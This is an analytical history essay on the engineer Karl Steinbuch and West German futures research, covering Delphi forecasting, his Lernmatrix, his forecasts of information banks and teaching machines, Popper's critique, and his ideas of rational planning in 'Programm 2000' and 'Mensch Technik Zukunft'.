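# Karl Steinbuch and West German futurology: "Programm 2000" and "Mensch Technik Zukunft"

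## Who Karl Steinbuch was and what West German futures research set out to do

Karl Steinbuch (1917–2005) was a German communications engineer and cyberneticist who became one of the best-known voices of West German futures research (Zukunftsforschung) in the late 1960s. The field formed around 1960, and its members tried to foresee possible futures by scientific means and to help shape them. Steinbuch believed that technology would be the strongest cause of change in the coming decades, that scientists could forecast technical change, and that society should use these forecasts to plan rationally. He set out his programme in two books, "Programm 2000" (1970) and "Mensch Technik Zukunft" (1971, "Man, Technology, Future"). Computer scientists know him for the Lernmatrix, an early learning circuit, and for coining Informatik, the German word for computer science.

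Steinbuch took up futures research, a field others had founded, in the mid-1960s, when it was a popular topic. He brought an engineer's confidence and a large audience to it. Most of the methods then in use came from American military planning. According to the historian Elke Seefried in *Zukünfte* (2015), he had only limited interest in working out what kind of science futures research should be.

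### Forecasting methods from the think tanks

American officials had tried systematic forecasting before the war. A committee under the sociologist William Ogburn, which President Herbert Hoover set up in 1929, reported on social trends in 1933 and on technology in 1937. Its members sorted past developments and projected them into the future, a method called trend extrapolation. They believed that technical innovation changes the economy, which then changes society. Thirty years later, Steinbuch also put technology first in this sequence.

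The Second World War brought mathematicians into this work. British scientists attached to the armed forces studied how to use existing weapons more effectively, and found from statistics on sinkings that varying the detonation depth of depth charges raised the chance of a hit. The Americans adopted this "operational research" in 1942. After the war, General Henry Arnold of the US Air Force wanted to keep such expertise available and put ten million dollars of research money into Project RAND, at the Douglas aircraft company in California. In 1948 the project became the RAND Corporation, an independent non-profit institute funded largely by government contracts. It was the model Europeans had in mind when they spoke of think tanks.

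Seefried traces RAND's forecasting methods to game theory, rational choice theory and cybernetics. Steinbuch drew on cybernetics, the study of control, feedback and information processing in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener came to it through the "antiaircraft predictor", a wartime device meant to estimate where an enemy aircraft would fly so that gunners could aim ahead of it. Cybernetics centres on the control loop, in which a signal carries the difference between a system's actual output and its target value back to the input, which changes until the difference disappears. Wiener maintained that biological, technical and social systems all depend on such transfers of messages, and that the same mathematics describes them.

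Feedback control appealed to planners because a forecast did not have to be right the first time if a government could adjust its plans as the effects of its measures appeared. But a control loop needs a target, and the mathematics does not determine what a society's target should be. Much of the later argument over Steinbuch is about this problem.

RAND's researchers built computer simulations so they could run a modelled process many times and see which outcomes occurred most often. They also wrote scenarios, which described how the future would look if a few chosen factors changed. The simplest kind of scenario was trend extrapolation, which extended one or more factors in a straight line. These methods work best where the underlying regularities are stable. As Seefried points out, simulation suited problems in physics far better than the political and strategic questions to which RAND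 soon applied it.

The Delphi method relied instead on asking people. In the early 1950s, the mathematician and philosopher Olaf Helmer and his colleagues at RAND tried it on seven experts, who estimated how many bombs a certain military purpose would require. The experts never met, because Helmer's team thought face-to-face debate made people defend positions they had already taken or give way to the most persuasive speaker. They answered five rounds of questionnaires, receiving a summary of the group's earlier answers before each new round, and their estimates drew closer together.

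In 1964 Helmer and the engineer Theodore Gordon used the method on a much larger scale. They questioned more than eighty experts, mostly engineers, physicists and mathematicians, about the next fifty years and beyond. The experts first named inventions and upheavals that seemed needed and feasible, then estimated when each would happen. Those who disagreed with the majority explained why. According to the middle estimates, there would be international communication by computer, mines on the Moon and human flights to Mars by 2000. The middle estimate for world population in 2050 was seven billion, which it passed in 2011. A third of the panel expected automation to cause social unrest, and a quarter expected a major war within twenty-five years.

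Repeated questioning produces agreement, but agreement among engineers is weak evidence of how space travel will develop. Helmer's team knew that the method had limited reliability and defended it by arguing that long-range planning cannot do without intuition. Steinbuch had fewer reservations and reported the study's results to German readers with admiration, as proof that technical change on this scale called for more foresight.

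### "Futures" in the plural, and a state that wanted to plan

The people who began to call themselves futures researchers shared the idea that there is no single future. The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel coined the word "futuribles" for possible futures around 1960, and Helmer wrote in 1967 of "a multitude of possible futures, with associated probabilities that can be estimated". If there were many futures, people could choose among them. The plural also had a political meaning in the Cold War, since it contrasted the open future of the West with the determined one of Marxist doctrine.

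The founders also felt that science, technology and society were changing faster and faster, so people had to look further ahead and could rely less on past experience. They thought the same progress had supplied the computer and the new methods that made looking ahead possible. Trend extrapolation fits this view badly because it relies entirely on the past.

Central planning had a bad reputation in West Germany in the 1950s, largely because East Germany practised it. By the mid-1960s, economic growth, Keynesian economics and a general appetite for reform had made planning respectable in all the main parties. Politicians and scientists also worried about a "technological gap" between Western Europe and the United States. In early 1969 the Social Democrats, then governing in coalition with the Christian Democrats, declared that science had advanced enough for politicians to look ahead, prevent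 undesirable developments and start desirable ones.

New institutions followed, including the Zentrum Berlin für Zukunftsforschung (Berlin Centre for Futures Research), a research institute founded in 1968. It aimed to work out solutions to problems that stood in the way of progress, or soon would, and to give politicians a basis for decisions. Its head, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked for NASA and favoured computer-based systems analysis. In its founding paper, the centre borrowed Helmer's language about possible futures almost word for word and demanded that people stop being "spectators of contemporary history". The Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen (Society for Questions of the Future) was an association for the field. Seefried treats the society's founding and crisis together, as a story of how West German futures research became ideological.

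### From telephone engineering to "Automat und Mensch"

Steinbuch came to futures research from industry. He studied physics in Stuttgart and received his doctorate there in 1944. He also joined the Nazi Party and its students' league, and served in the war. From 1948 to 1958 he worked at Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), a Stuttgart maker of telephone equipment and computers, where he rose to head of development. His main achievement there was a system that automated ordering and dispatch for the mail-order company Quelle. SEL called it the "Informatik-System Quelle", and the word "Informatik" came into general use.

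In 1958 the Technical University of Karlsruhe appointed Steinbuch to its chair of telecommunications. He had no habilitation, the second thesis that a German professor normally needs, but the faculty wanted someone with practical experience. The historian Philipp Aumann (2007), in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, describes how Steinbuch turned the chair into an institute for information processing, with a research group on pattern recognition from 1960. Steinbuch told a Karlsruhe audience in 1959 that programming was the bottleneck. Engineers could write programs for numerical work, he said, but they did not know where to begin with tasks such as translating a text. He wanted machines that would find the necessary steps themselves, and he expected learning systems to become important in many areas over the coming decades.

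The Lernmatrix ("learning matrix"), which he described in print in 1961, was his first attempt at one. It was an electrical circuit that imitated the conditioned reflex, the process by which Pavlov's dogs learned to connect a signal with food. In the learning phase, the operator fed in a set of features together with their meaning, such as the features of a written character and its name, and the circuit connected the two. In the second phase, which Steinbuch called the "Kannphase" (the phase in which the circuit "can" do the task), the operator fed in only the features and the circuit returned the meaning. It could also return the features when given the meaning. Because it sorted similar signals into types, it was supposed to give the right answer even when the input was somewhat distorted.

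Steinbuch also made a forecast about the circuit itself, the Lernmatrix, when he pitched it to a director of SEL in August 1960. He called it a "magic wand for learning processes" and spoke of his own "very optimistic prognosis", but conceded that he could hardly name an immediate use for it. SEL withdrew its support in November 1961. It helped him obtain a patent in 1965, but no other company would pay for development, and by about 1970 his own institute had given up on building the circuit because a program on an ordinary computer could simulate learning more easily. Judgements of the Lernmatrix still differ widely. The computer pioneer Friedrich L. Bauer told Aumann that it was "utter humbug", while the electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg has called Steinbuch an unjustly forgotten pioneer of artificial neural networks. When interest in such networks revived in the 1980s, German researchers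 took them from the United States and did not refer to Steinbuch.

In *Automat und Mensch* (1961), a book "on human and machine intelligence" that became a bestseller, Steinbuch claimed that human thought can be analysed rationally in the same way as metabolism. He wrote that what we observe of the mind is the intake, processing, storage and output of information, and that nothing suggests we need assumptions beyond physics to explain it. From this he drew a "thesis of cybernetics", which held that the arrangement of an organism's parts and their physical interaction can in principle completely explain its mental life. His chief evidence was that machines had begun to do things that had until recently been considered uniquely human. He thought that building a machine as large and complex as the human nervous system was a question of expense.

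He hedged this more than his critics acknowledged. He wrote that brain and computer have almost nothing in common in substance or structure, and resemble each other only in that both achieve results one can call "mental". This concession weakens his case, because if two systems can reach the same result by different means, a working machine does not show how the brain does it. Aumann also argues that his reasoning was circular, since Steinbuch knew little physiology, built a circuit according to his own idea of how learning works, and then cited the circuit as confirmation of the idea. The Lernmatrix showed only that one simple kind of learning needs nothing more than electrical parts. His belief that this held for the whole mind was conjecture, and he carried it into futures research, where he treated societies, too, as systems that process information and that one can therefore analyse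 and steer.

By the mid-1960s Steinbuch was losing touch with research. Seefried says this was because he did not keep up with the change from analogue to digital technology. His institute carried on with its work, much of it on automatic evaluation of aerial photographs for the defence ministry, while he lectured, broadcast and wrote for the general public. The Viennese computer scientist Heinz Zemanek thought that the reception of *Automat und Mensch*, both hostile and friendly, had given him a mission. Steinbuch complained that Germans enjoyed the comforts of technology but thought it no disgrace to be ignorant of it. He argued that a country that contributed too little to technical progress would lose its standard of living and its political influence.

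Steinbuch mixed optimism about technology with warnings. He compared technical progress to a vehicle racing ahead with nobody at the controls, and gave nuclear weapons as the example. Seefried reads such passages partly as a rhetorical technique, because dramatizing a crisis and offering cybernetics as the remedy made his own subject seem indispensable. She also suspects that he was really uneasy, and that cybernetics gave him a form of order that looked free of politics after he had lived through the collapse of 1945. This is a guess about his motives, but it would explain why he defended cybernetics so heatedly. From 1966 he described "Zukunftsforschung" as a new scientific activity, which he limited to forecasts reached by tested procedures.

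### Seefried's three styles

Writing half a century later, Seefried sorts the founders of futures research into three styles of thought. In the first, which she calls normative-ontological, she puts de Jouvenel and the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who asked what a good future would be and regarded foresight as more an art than a science. She places Steinbuch in the empirical-positivist style, along with Helmer, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Positivism here means the view that only observable, testable knowledge on the model of the natural sciences counts as science. These thinkers started from data and technical trends and asked what was probable.

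Ossip K. Flechtheim and Robert Jungk were the leading West German figures in the critical-emancipatory style. Flechtheim, a political scientist and former communist who had fled the Nazis, had introduced the word "futurology" in an American journal at the end of 1945. He used it to mean a study of the future that combined forecasting with planning and philosophy, though many people later used it for the whole field. Jungk, a science journalist, was also a refugee from Nazism. Both wanted research on the future to help free people from the political and economic structures that confined them, and both insisted that a researcher's position in society influences his findings.

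Seefried's scheme does not fit the people in it neatly. Helmer thought hard about what justifies a forecast, while Steinbuch, by her own account, hardly did. The Delphi method, which she counts as empirical-positivist at its core, rests on intuition and partly on what the experts wished for. In 1968 Steinbuch argued for "desirable futures", contradicting what he had written earlier. *Gesellschaftspolitische Bestandsaufnahme und Vorausschau eines Kybernetikers*, a sympathetic article in a trade-union monthly in May 1968, made no distinction between the camps. It grouped Steinbuch with Flechtheim and the sociologist Richard F. Behrendt as scholars who had left the ivory tower to argue for reason and planned foresight. A year later Steinbuch was in open conflict with Jungk.

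## What Steinbuch counted as a forecast

Steinbuch gave his fullest account of forecasting in *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society", 1966), a book on the history and future of communications engineering. He returned to the subject in *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed", 1968), a bestseller in which he blamed West Germany's technical backwardness on its intellectual traditions. Seefried quotes the books from their 1969 and 1970 editions, so some of the wording may date from a few years after the first printings.

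### A narrow definition

In the 1966 book, Steinbuch defined futures research as all scientific work that supplies "information about future technical and social situations". He then limited the field to researchers who used tested procedures and logic, "especially mathematics", to reach "certain or probable statements" about the future. He spoke of forecasts, whereas de Jouvenel spoke more cautiously of conjectures.

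Steinbuch did not count free imagination as forecasting, because he thought the real intellectual work lay in collecting facts and working out how they affect one another. In a 1969 essay quoted in Hahn's *Von Unsinn bis Untergang* (2006), he wrote that designing the future was a job for "research groups and computers" and no longer for solitary philosophers and prophets. He also excluded proclaiming goals. In his view, futures researchers should observe developments from a distance and without value judgements, though he loosened this rule in 1968, when he called for desirable futures as well. Finally, he excluded opinion polls that went beyond experts in the subject, because he believed they led too far from scientific knowledge.

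In all three cases Steinbuch wanted to keep people's wishes and guesses out of the result. But the Delphi study he admired also collected guesses, though from experts. He had promised to use a procedure to decide what counted as a forecast, yet in practice he relied on his trust in experts.

### Truth as successful prediction

Steinbuch wrote in *Falsch programmiert* that when scientists disagree, they set up the disputed process in an experiment and compare what happens with what each side claimed. His test of truth was whether something "regularly permits correct forecasts".

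This test suits engineers, who can settle a disagreement about a circuit by building it and measuring the output as often as they like. A forecast about West Germany in the year 2000 can be checked only once, decades later, when it is too late to use the forecast for planning. Scoring a forecaster on many short-range forecasts helps little, because a good record over two years is weak evidence of accuracy over thirty. Theories can also pass the test for the wrong reasons, as when Ptolemy's followers forecast the positions of the planets for centuries using a model with the Earth at the centre.

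Steinbuch knew that Karl Popper's philosophy, critical rationalism, challenged his view of forecasting. It holds that scientists can never prove a theory, only try to refute it, and that a theory that survives remains provisional. In *Die informierte Gesellschaft* Steinbuch called this only "half right". He conceded in a 1968 essay that nobody can predict the future exactly, so he presumably agreed with Popper that certainty is impossible but still thought that forecasts could be correct.

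Steinbuch and Popper both counted a failed prediction against a theory, but Steinbuch took regular successes as a sign that the theory was true, while Popper thought they showed only that nobody had refuted it yet. This difference matters a great deal for trend extrapolation. Popper insisted that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as certain conditions do, so a forecaster who does not know those conditions cannot tell when it will end.

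### The computer's part

Steinbuch thought futures research needed ideas from intelligent individuals, critical discussion among experts, and large computers to connect the facts. He considered the computer's influence "decisive". A learning machine of the kind he had tried to start developing with the Lernmatrix would store the experience of earlier simulations and use it in later ones, so researchers could calculate where each decision led. In *Falsch programmiert* he expected that people would eventually call a thought process "rational" if a computer could reproduce it. *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft*, Heyder's (1968) friendly review in the trade-union monthly, quotes another passage from the book, in which Steinbuch called the computer a "catalyst of enlightenment". He meant that faster calculation and larger memories would allow rational study of problems that people had traditionally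 regarded as irrational.

A simulation works out what follows from the assumptions people give it, and it can do this for far more factors than a person can keep in mind. If a modeller guesses how voters will react to unemployment, the consequences the computer calculates from that guess are no more certain than the guess itself.

Steinbuch did not encounter this difficulty because he ran no simulations. Seefried finds that he praised the computer's power to connect facts but offered rather one-dimensional trend extrapolations, most of them about computers. Computers had become faster, and he expected that to continue. In the mid-1960s he noted that their storage capacity had been growing exponentially and supposed that it would keep doing so. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore made his much better-known forecast about the number of components on a chip. Both forecasts could be made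 by plotting past figures on logarithmic paper and extending the line, and both were right for decades.

Seefried thinks that Steinbuch relied on Herman Kahn here. Kahn was more open about the method and called his own long-range extrapolations "surprise-free". According to Hahn, Kahn also expected East Germany to become a middle power, along with Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia; it ceased to exist in 1990. Extrapolation had worked for computer memory but failed badly for a state, and Steinbuch had an argument for expecting this difference.

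### Why technology should be easier to forecast

He set the argument out briefly in *Die informierte Gesellschaft*. It has four steps:

1. Technology will be the strongest component of future change.
2. Technical innovations take a long time to develop and need a lot of money.
3. Technical change is therefore fairly steady.
4. Because it is steady, one can forecast it with a higher probability than other kinds of change.

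The claim that technology is the strongest cause of change is hard to test, since there is no common measure for the effects of, say, the computer and German reunification. Steinbuch also undermined the claim himself when he argued in *Falsch programmiert* that West Germany lagged behind the United States mainly for intellectual reasons, because an ideology hostile to technical progress had a hold on the country. If attitudes decide how much technology a country develops, a forecaster has to forecast attitudes too, and they have no development time to look up. Even a correct forecast of a machine would leave open how people use it, and Steinbuch had promised information about "social situations" as well as technical ones.

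The point about long development times is much stronger. The economist Gerhard Mensch later studied past inventions and found that an invention took around fifty years on average to become a marketable product, though the interval was tending to shrink. A forecaster who knows what is in the laboratories therefore knows something about the next few decades. Large budgets also help forecasters, because they are hard to hide and governments seldom spend them without serious thought. But sponsors can still withdraw them, as SEL did with the Lernmatrix, and some innovations cost little once others have paid for the groundwork. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 as a modest project at the physics laboratory CERN, built on existing networks.

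Whether technical change is steady depends on what one measures. Memory capacity and computing speed grew steadily, but the uses of computers did not. Steinbuch also believed that innovations were following one another faster and faster, because a growing share of people worked in development and computers made their research more efficient. Acceleration can be regular, as exponential growth is. But if development times shrink, the long lead time on which he based the whole argument gets shorter every decade, and forecasters get less warning.

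The last step, from a trend being steady to its being predictable, holds only while the causes of the trend persist. A forecaster has to understand why memory is getting cheaper to say what would stop it, and Steinbuch's extrapolations mostly gave the curve of a trend without explaining it.

### Popper, Jungk and a possible reply

Popper opened *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) with a more general argument against forecasting history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can scientifically predict a future discovery, because anyone who could state it would already have made it. So no one can predict the course of history. The argument applies more strongly to Steinbuch than to most, because he made technology the main cause of change, and technology depends on new knowledge more than almost anything else does.

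Jungk also had two more practical objections, that inventions arrive by surprise and that a forecast alters what it predicts. According to Hahn, he complained in 1972 that futures research had almost no theory and gained its insights as by-products of practical forecasting. Steinbuch's four steps are a fair example of the theory Jungk found missing.

Dobroć and Rothenhäusler describe the television film *Richtung 2000* ("Towards 2000"), which the broadcaster ZDF showed in February 1972, in *2000 Revisited* (2020). In the film, a bachelor called Herr B. gets up on 25 October 2000, receives his newspaper by fax and takes a very fast train to work. The film-makers were right about trains at 300 kilometres an hour but missed home computers, e-mail, the internet as we know it and mobile phones. This fits Steinbuch's argument rather well, because fast trains need decades of work and a great deal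 of public money. The film-makers went wrong over small, cheap devices, which changed daily life more.

Steinbuch's best reply to Popper, and to Jungk's point about surprise, would have been to separate discovery from spread. The transistor and the digital computer dated from the 1940s, so someone writing in 1966 about the year 2000 could restrict himself to forecasting the spread of existing inventions, without knowing what scientists would discover in 1990. Those thirty-four years are well within Mensch's fifty. Popper himself allowed social predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. The reply works, but it limits Steinbuch to forecasting that known machines would become cheaper and more common. He would have to stay silent about anything that depended on a new idea.

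Steinbuch had a weaker answer to the objection that forecasts alter what they predict. A forecast of shortage can cause the shortage by setting off panic buying. A warning can lead people to prevent what it warns of, and Dobroć and Rothenhäusler treat this as a reason why nobody can properly evaluate past forecasts. Seefried finds that the early futures researchers gave such effects little thought. Economic forecasters were more careful. The research company Prognos kept some results confidential and published parts of them only after a delay. Steinbuch could have said that a planner corrects the forecast as people react, as a control loop does. But in 1969 he wanted far-sighted scientists to run "early warning systems" for society. If the public listened and averted the danger, the forecast would turn out wrong, and the theory behind it would have failed his own test of truth.

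### Information banks

Steinbuch's best-known forecast is the "information banks". In *Die informierte Gesellschaft* he described large computer stores that would gather data from statistical offices and other collections. Governments and administrators would use them most, but citizens could also consult them over the telephone network. As stores of knowledge open to everyone, they would replace the old encyclopaedias. He was still working on the subject in December 1971, when he sent off an article on information-bank systems and the future, according to *"Manuskripte 1970/71", Teil 1*, an Archivportal-D catalogue entry for his papers.

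He based this forecast on two facts he knew well. Computer memories were growing, and nearly every office and a rising number of homes had a telephone line. Once a memory could hold an encyclopaedia, telephone lines could carry its entries to those offices and homes. This didn't depend on any unknown invention, so it is the kind of forecast that Popper's argument doesn't rule out.

Most of it came true. In 1983 the West German post office opened Bildschirmtext, a service that sent pages of text over the telephone line to a television set, though it attracted far fewer subscribers than the post office had hoped. In the 1990s people connected to the internet over the same lines, and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* ended its print edition in 2012. By 2026 people were using mobile phones to ask questions of search engines and AI chatbots. Chatbots differ from Steinbuch's bank in that they compose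 answers instead of retrieving stored ones.

Steinbuch was less accurate about how information banks would be organised. He imagined official collections that experts filled and citizens consulted, but volunteers write Wikipedia, and much of what people read online comes from other users. The information bank was evidently a stock idea by 1972, and the ZDF film also pictured it as an institution. In the film, Herr B. works at a data bank that sells scientific findings to universities, hospitals and politicians.

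### Teaching machines

Steinbuch also expected a "Lehrautomat", or teaching machine, which he described in the same book and in the 1968 essay on the year 2000. Each pupil would call up the school syllabus in small steps over a telephone line, at his or her own speed, and then answer multiple-choice questions on them. He thought such machines would partly replace the teacher, at least in the Volksschule, the elementary school that most German children then attended.

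American psychologists had been experimenting with this "programmed instruction" since the 1950s, and Kahn was also forecasting computerised learning. Steinbuch found the idea plausible because he regarded learning as taking in and storing information. In *Falsch programmiert* he called the difference between programming a machine for skilled work and training an apprentice "very superficial". On this view, a teacher mainly transmits information and checks that it has arrived, so a machine on a telephone line can do much of the job.

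Only the technical half of the forecast has come true. Children practise vocabulary and arithmetic with software that breaks the work into small steps and marks answers at once, and in 2026 they can also ask a chatbot to explain a sum in several ways. But a teacher still takes almost every primary-school class. Steinbuch correctly extended a trend in machines, but his conclusion about teachers rested on a theory of what they do, and the growth of computer memory was no evidence for that theory. A teacher of seven-year-olds also has to keep order, notice who is unhappy and get children to want to learn. The Volksschule was also a poor subject for a forecast, since most federal states were then splitting it into separate primary and secondary schools.

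Seefried reads the multiple-choice test as a sign that Steinbuch understood knowledge in binary terms, as right or wrong. This is a little harsh, because in a passage of *Falsch programmiert* that Heyder quotes, he wrote that people would have less and less use for pre-programmed behaviour and would have to act sensibly in situations nobody could think out in advance. He therefore wanted schools to teach logic, semantics and cybernetics, so that pupils could find their way in unfamiliar surroundings. A machine that checks answers fixed beforehand is an odd way to prepare them for that. The passage is also awkward for his theory of forecasting, because it told teachers to expect situations nobody could predict, although he said elsewhere that science could foresee the future.

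## Rational planning in "Programm 2000" and "Mensch Technik Zukunft"

Steinbuch's call for new school subjects was part of a wider attack on German education that he made in *Falsch programmiert* in 1968. He followed it with "Programm 2000", "Mensch Technik Zukunft" and a television series. During these years he turned from forecasting technical change to asking what West Germans should do about it.

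### The charge in "Falsch programmiert"

Steinbuch wrote that "the German problem" was "wrongly programmed intelligence". In a passage Heyder quotes, he said that West Germans did not lack diligence, courage or intelligence, and blamed the country's hopeless condition on its miserable philosophy. He added that perhaps they did lack these qualities, since they were too lazy, cowardly or stupid to notice how miserable it was.

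He called this philosophy the "Hinterwelt" ("the world behind"), a word that recalls Nietzsche's mockery of people who believe in a world beyond this one. He traced it to Romanticism and political reaction. He argued that it led people to waste their strength and hopes on something beyond reality and kept society from thinking seriously about its future. He also accused its followers of using their control of education, journalism and appointments to exclude rival ways of thinking.

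Steinbuch thought a philosophical doctrine that assigned mind and body to separate worlds could do much harm, because people who believed it also separated thought from action and morality from behaviour. His example was the harmless family men who had signed deportation orders under the Nazis as correctly as they had once signed delivery notes for children's milk. He held German philosophers partly responsible, because many had taught ways of thinking that led straight to National Socialism.

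This is poor history, because engineers trained in the causal thinking Steinbuch recommended also served the Nazi regime, for example by building the V-2 rocket with concentration-camp labour. Steinbuch himself was a physicist and had been a party member.

Steinbuch said that West Germans treated technology with "downright grotesque disregard", and Seefried reports that he saw this in schools, universities and the priorities of research policy. American universities and think tanks, by contrast, had plenty of money. According to Hahn, he spoke of "two cultures", one of humanities scholars who boasted of knowing nothing about science and the other of young engineers working in inadequate conditions. He thought West Germany was furthest behind in aerospace and computing.

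The gap in computing was real, and the American company IBM dominated the West German market. But the same schools and universities had trained the engineers behind West Germany's successful car, chemical and machine-tool industries, so contempt for technology can hardly have been the main cause. American computer makers had a much larger home market and large military orders. The federal government had already begun a support programme for data processing in 1967, a year before Steinbuch's book came out. Seefried points out that Steinbuch was defending his own profession when he appealed to the national interest. This helps explain why he exaggerated, although it does not make him wrong.

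### What he wanted to change

Steinbuch put education first because he thought any discussion of alternatives was a waste of time as long as the Hinterwelt kept its monopoly on schooling. Quoting a writer he names as H. Kilian, he called for an "intellectual revolution" based on symbolic logic, semantics, psychoanalysis and the critique of ideology. He wanted people to recognise much of what then passed for literary culture as mental neglect. Psychoanalysis is a strange choice for someone who judged theories by their forecasts, since Popper used it as a standard example of a theory that no observation could refute.

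Steinbuch admitted that rationalism doesn't help someone comfort another person and can't replace faith. He wrote that a believer has the happiness of constancy but finds it harder to adapt, while a scientist can adapt to anything but feels forsaken. He criticised the churches for always doing the right thing too late, but worried about what would become of a society that gave up Christianity entirely.

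Steinbuch's economic proposals were well to the left. He was fairly sure that society would have to control raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication in a technically perfected world, because otherwise individual egoism would decide how they were used. Since he considered this unavoidable in the long run, he wanted to work towards it gradually and without a revolution. He also saw little reason to keep private management, since taxpayers had to step in whenever it ended in catastrophe. He declared himself a socialist because he thought only socialism could distribute the remaining work sensibly and keep the new means of power from being used for destruction.

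Steinbuch presented public control as something the future required, which made the policy seem to follow from the forecast. But other arrangements were possible, such as private ownership under strict regulation, and in the 1990s the German state privatised its telephone network.

Heyder did not make this objection. He called Steinbuch a helmsman who had plotted the course more or less correctly, and his trade-union readers were likely to welcome the passages on socialism.

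### Two books and a television series

Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt, the Stuttgart house that had published *Falsch programmiert*, published Steinbuch's *Programm 2000* in 1970, at just over two hundred pages. Librarians catalogued it under futurology, educational reform and technical progress, so education evidently remained central to his programme. A paperback followed in 1971, and its second edition in 1972 brought the print run to 35,000 copies. These records list the book's subjects but not its argument. Steinbuch's programme is better documented in *Falsch programmiert* and his shorter writings up to 1970, but these do not show how far he repeated or changed it in *Programm 2000* and *Mensch Technik Zukunft*.

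"Mensch Technik Zukunft" was both a book and a television series in 1971. The series had the subtitle "Basic knowledge for tomorrow's problems", and its scripts are among Steinbuch's papers in Karlsruhe, along with a letter from the broadcaster Süddeutscher Rundfunk. The archive record, Archivportal-D's *Drehbücher zur Fernsehreihe "Mensch – Technik – Zukunft"* (1971), lists thirteen episodes:

| Episodes | Subjects |
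|---|---|
| 1–2 | Rational planning of the future; creativity |
| 3–4 | Man and matter; energy |
| 5–7 | Regional and town planning; transport; environmental protection |
| 8–10 | Transmission of information; mass communication; computer science |
| 11–12 | Automation; programmed instruction |
| 13 | The control of technology |

Steinbuch appeared in every episode, though only about half were on subjects close to his own work. The series began with planning, ended with control, and in between dealt with the fields a planner would have to cover.

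By 1971, Steinbuch was presenting planning as more than a way to catch up with the Americans. One episode was devoted to environmental protection, a year before *The Limits to Growth*, the study commissioned by the Club of Rome, made the subject famous. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the interior minister responsible for environmental policy, was among the guests. Eduard Pestel, an engineer and Club of Rome member, took part in the first episode on rational planning.

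The guest list also shows whom he and the broadcaster considered competent to discuss the future. More than half of the roughly fifty guests were professors. Others included the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and a few politicians. Experts suited a series meant to give the public basic knowledge, but viewers saw little of how people without such knowledge might take part in planning.

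Steinbuch also received several prizes. KIT-Archiv's *Verleihung der Wilhelm-Bölsche-Medaille* (1969) records that he accepted this medal, also known as the Kosmos Prize, in Munich on 6 March 1969 and lectured on "Information and the Future". Klaus Biener lists further honours, including the Konrad Adenauer Prize for science, but attributes them to Steinbuch's scientific work and does not connect them with either book.

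### Three meanings of "rational"

Seefried writes that Steinbuch used the word "rational" almost like a magic formula, and she distinguishes three meanings. The first is scientific method, a way of thinking that prepares for action by looking for causal connections and putting observations in order. Steinbuch used the word in this sense when he suggested that people would one day call a thought process rational if a computer could reproduce it.

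This test has some merit because a person programming a computer has to state every step and assumption, so others can check them. A planner who claims that a new motorway will reduce a town's traffic would have to say how many drivers he expects to switch to it and why.

As a definition of rationality, though, the test can count bad reasoning as rational and sound judgement as irrational. A programmer can write a program that reproduces an astrologer's reasoning perfectly, but this does not make the horoscopes any better. In 1968 nobody could write a program that recognised a friend's face or weighed up a complicated illness as a good doctor does, but that did not make the doctor's judgement irrational. Under Steinbuch's test, it would have become rational only once someone could program it. His forecast about the use of the word has not come true either. Chatbots now write horoscopes, and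 people do not take this as evidence that astrology is rational.

In its second meaning, "rational" was the opposite of "ideological". Steinbuch thought ideologies were ways of thinking typical of particular groups. In his view, they came from a pre-scientific age, when people had few insights confirmed by experience and relied on mystical explanations. He believed the rapid growth of science had made them obsolete. He was especially concerned about doctrines of national or racial superiority, which could lead to total annihilation in an age of nuclear weapons. He wanted a "new ethics" free of ideology.

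Science can refute racists' factual claims, but it is much less clear that it can end disagreements between socialists and liberals, who may accept the same income figures and still differ over how much inequality is fair. Steinbuch had just declared himself a socialist, and he described this too as a matter of insight, "not a matter of metaphysics". This let him treat his own political position as knowledge and his opponents' as ideology. Seefried finds that his own fixation on technology had ideological features.

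The third meaning was critical judgement. Steinbuch argued that life was changing too fast for people to learn reasonable behaviour from tradition and a long upbringing, so each person needed the intellectual means to work out how to behave. He wrote that the future required people to have a say rather than submit. Seefried finds such statements mainly in 1968 and 1969, when Steinbuch was seeking contact with the Social Democrats and the movement for reform, and she thinks they sound hollow. He had reasons to court that audience, but the idea also follows from his belief, which he held before 1968, that the world was changing ever faster.

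Steinbuch also gave this third meaning a conservative turn, arguing that critical consciousness, "properly understood", is conservative because in a quickly changing world people can sometimes preserve what is valuable only by using new methods. Seefried therefore places him in the "technocratic conservatism" of the period, whose supporters combined enthusiasm for technical progress with conservative values. This label fits his later politics better than it fits the programme of 1968, which called for public control of energy and attacked inherited authority.

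The three meanings suit different tasks. Scientific method can show which of two power stations will produce cheaper electricity. Deciding whether a town should accept a small risk of a serious accident in return for the saving takes critical judgement, and a computer program can settle the question only if someone first specifies how much weight to give the risk. Steinbuch switched between the meanings without saying so, which gave judgements about goals some of the authority of calculations about means.

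Steinbuch even recommended computer-supported rationality for future "value systems". In *Falsch programmiert* he set three requirements for any such system. Its instructions had to serve human life, its statements had to accurately reflect reality, and people had to be able to put it into practice through a historical process. He recognized that hardly anyone would object to such abstract principles, but that disputes would begin when someone made them concrete. He wrote that the advice of experienced anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists should then count for more than "old parchments".

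Expert advice makes the consequences of a choice clearer, but it doesn't determine how to weigh them. A psychologist can say, for example, that long commutes make people unhappy. But if a new railway line would shorten the commute for ten thousand people and destroy the homes of fifty, its supporters and opponents can both say they are serving human life.

### The cybernetic state

Steinbuch's political ideal was the "cybernetic state", whose functions would be rationalised "to the highest perfection" but would serve only conscious human goals. He described it in *Falsch programmiert* and again in a 1969 essay, where he warned against being misled by supposed "Sachzwänge", constraints that appear to leave only one possible course. Man had to remain the "Kybernetes", the Greek word for helmsman from which cybernetics takes its name, and set the standards and goals.

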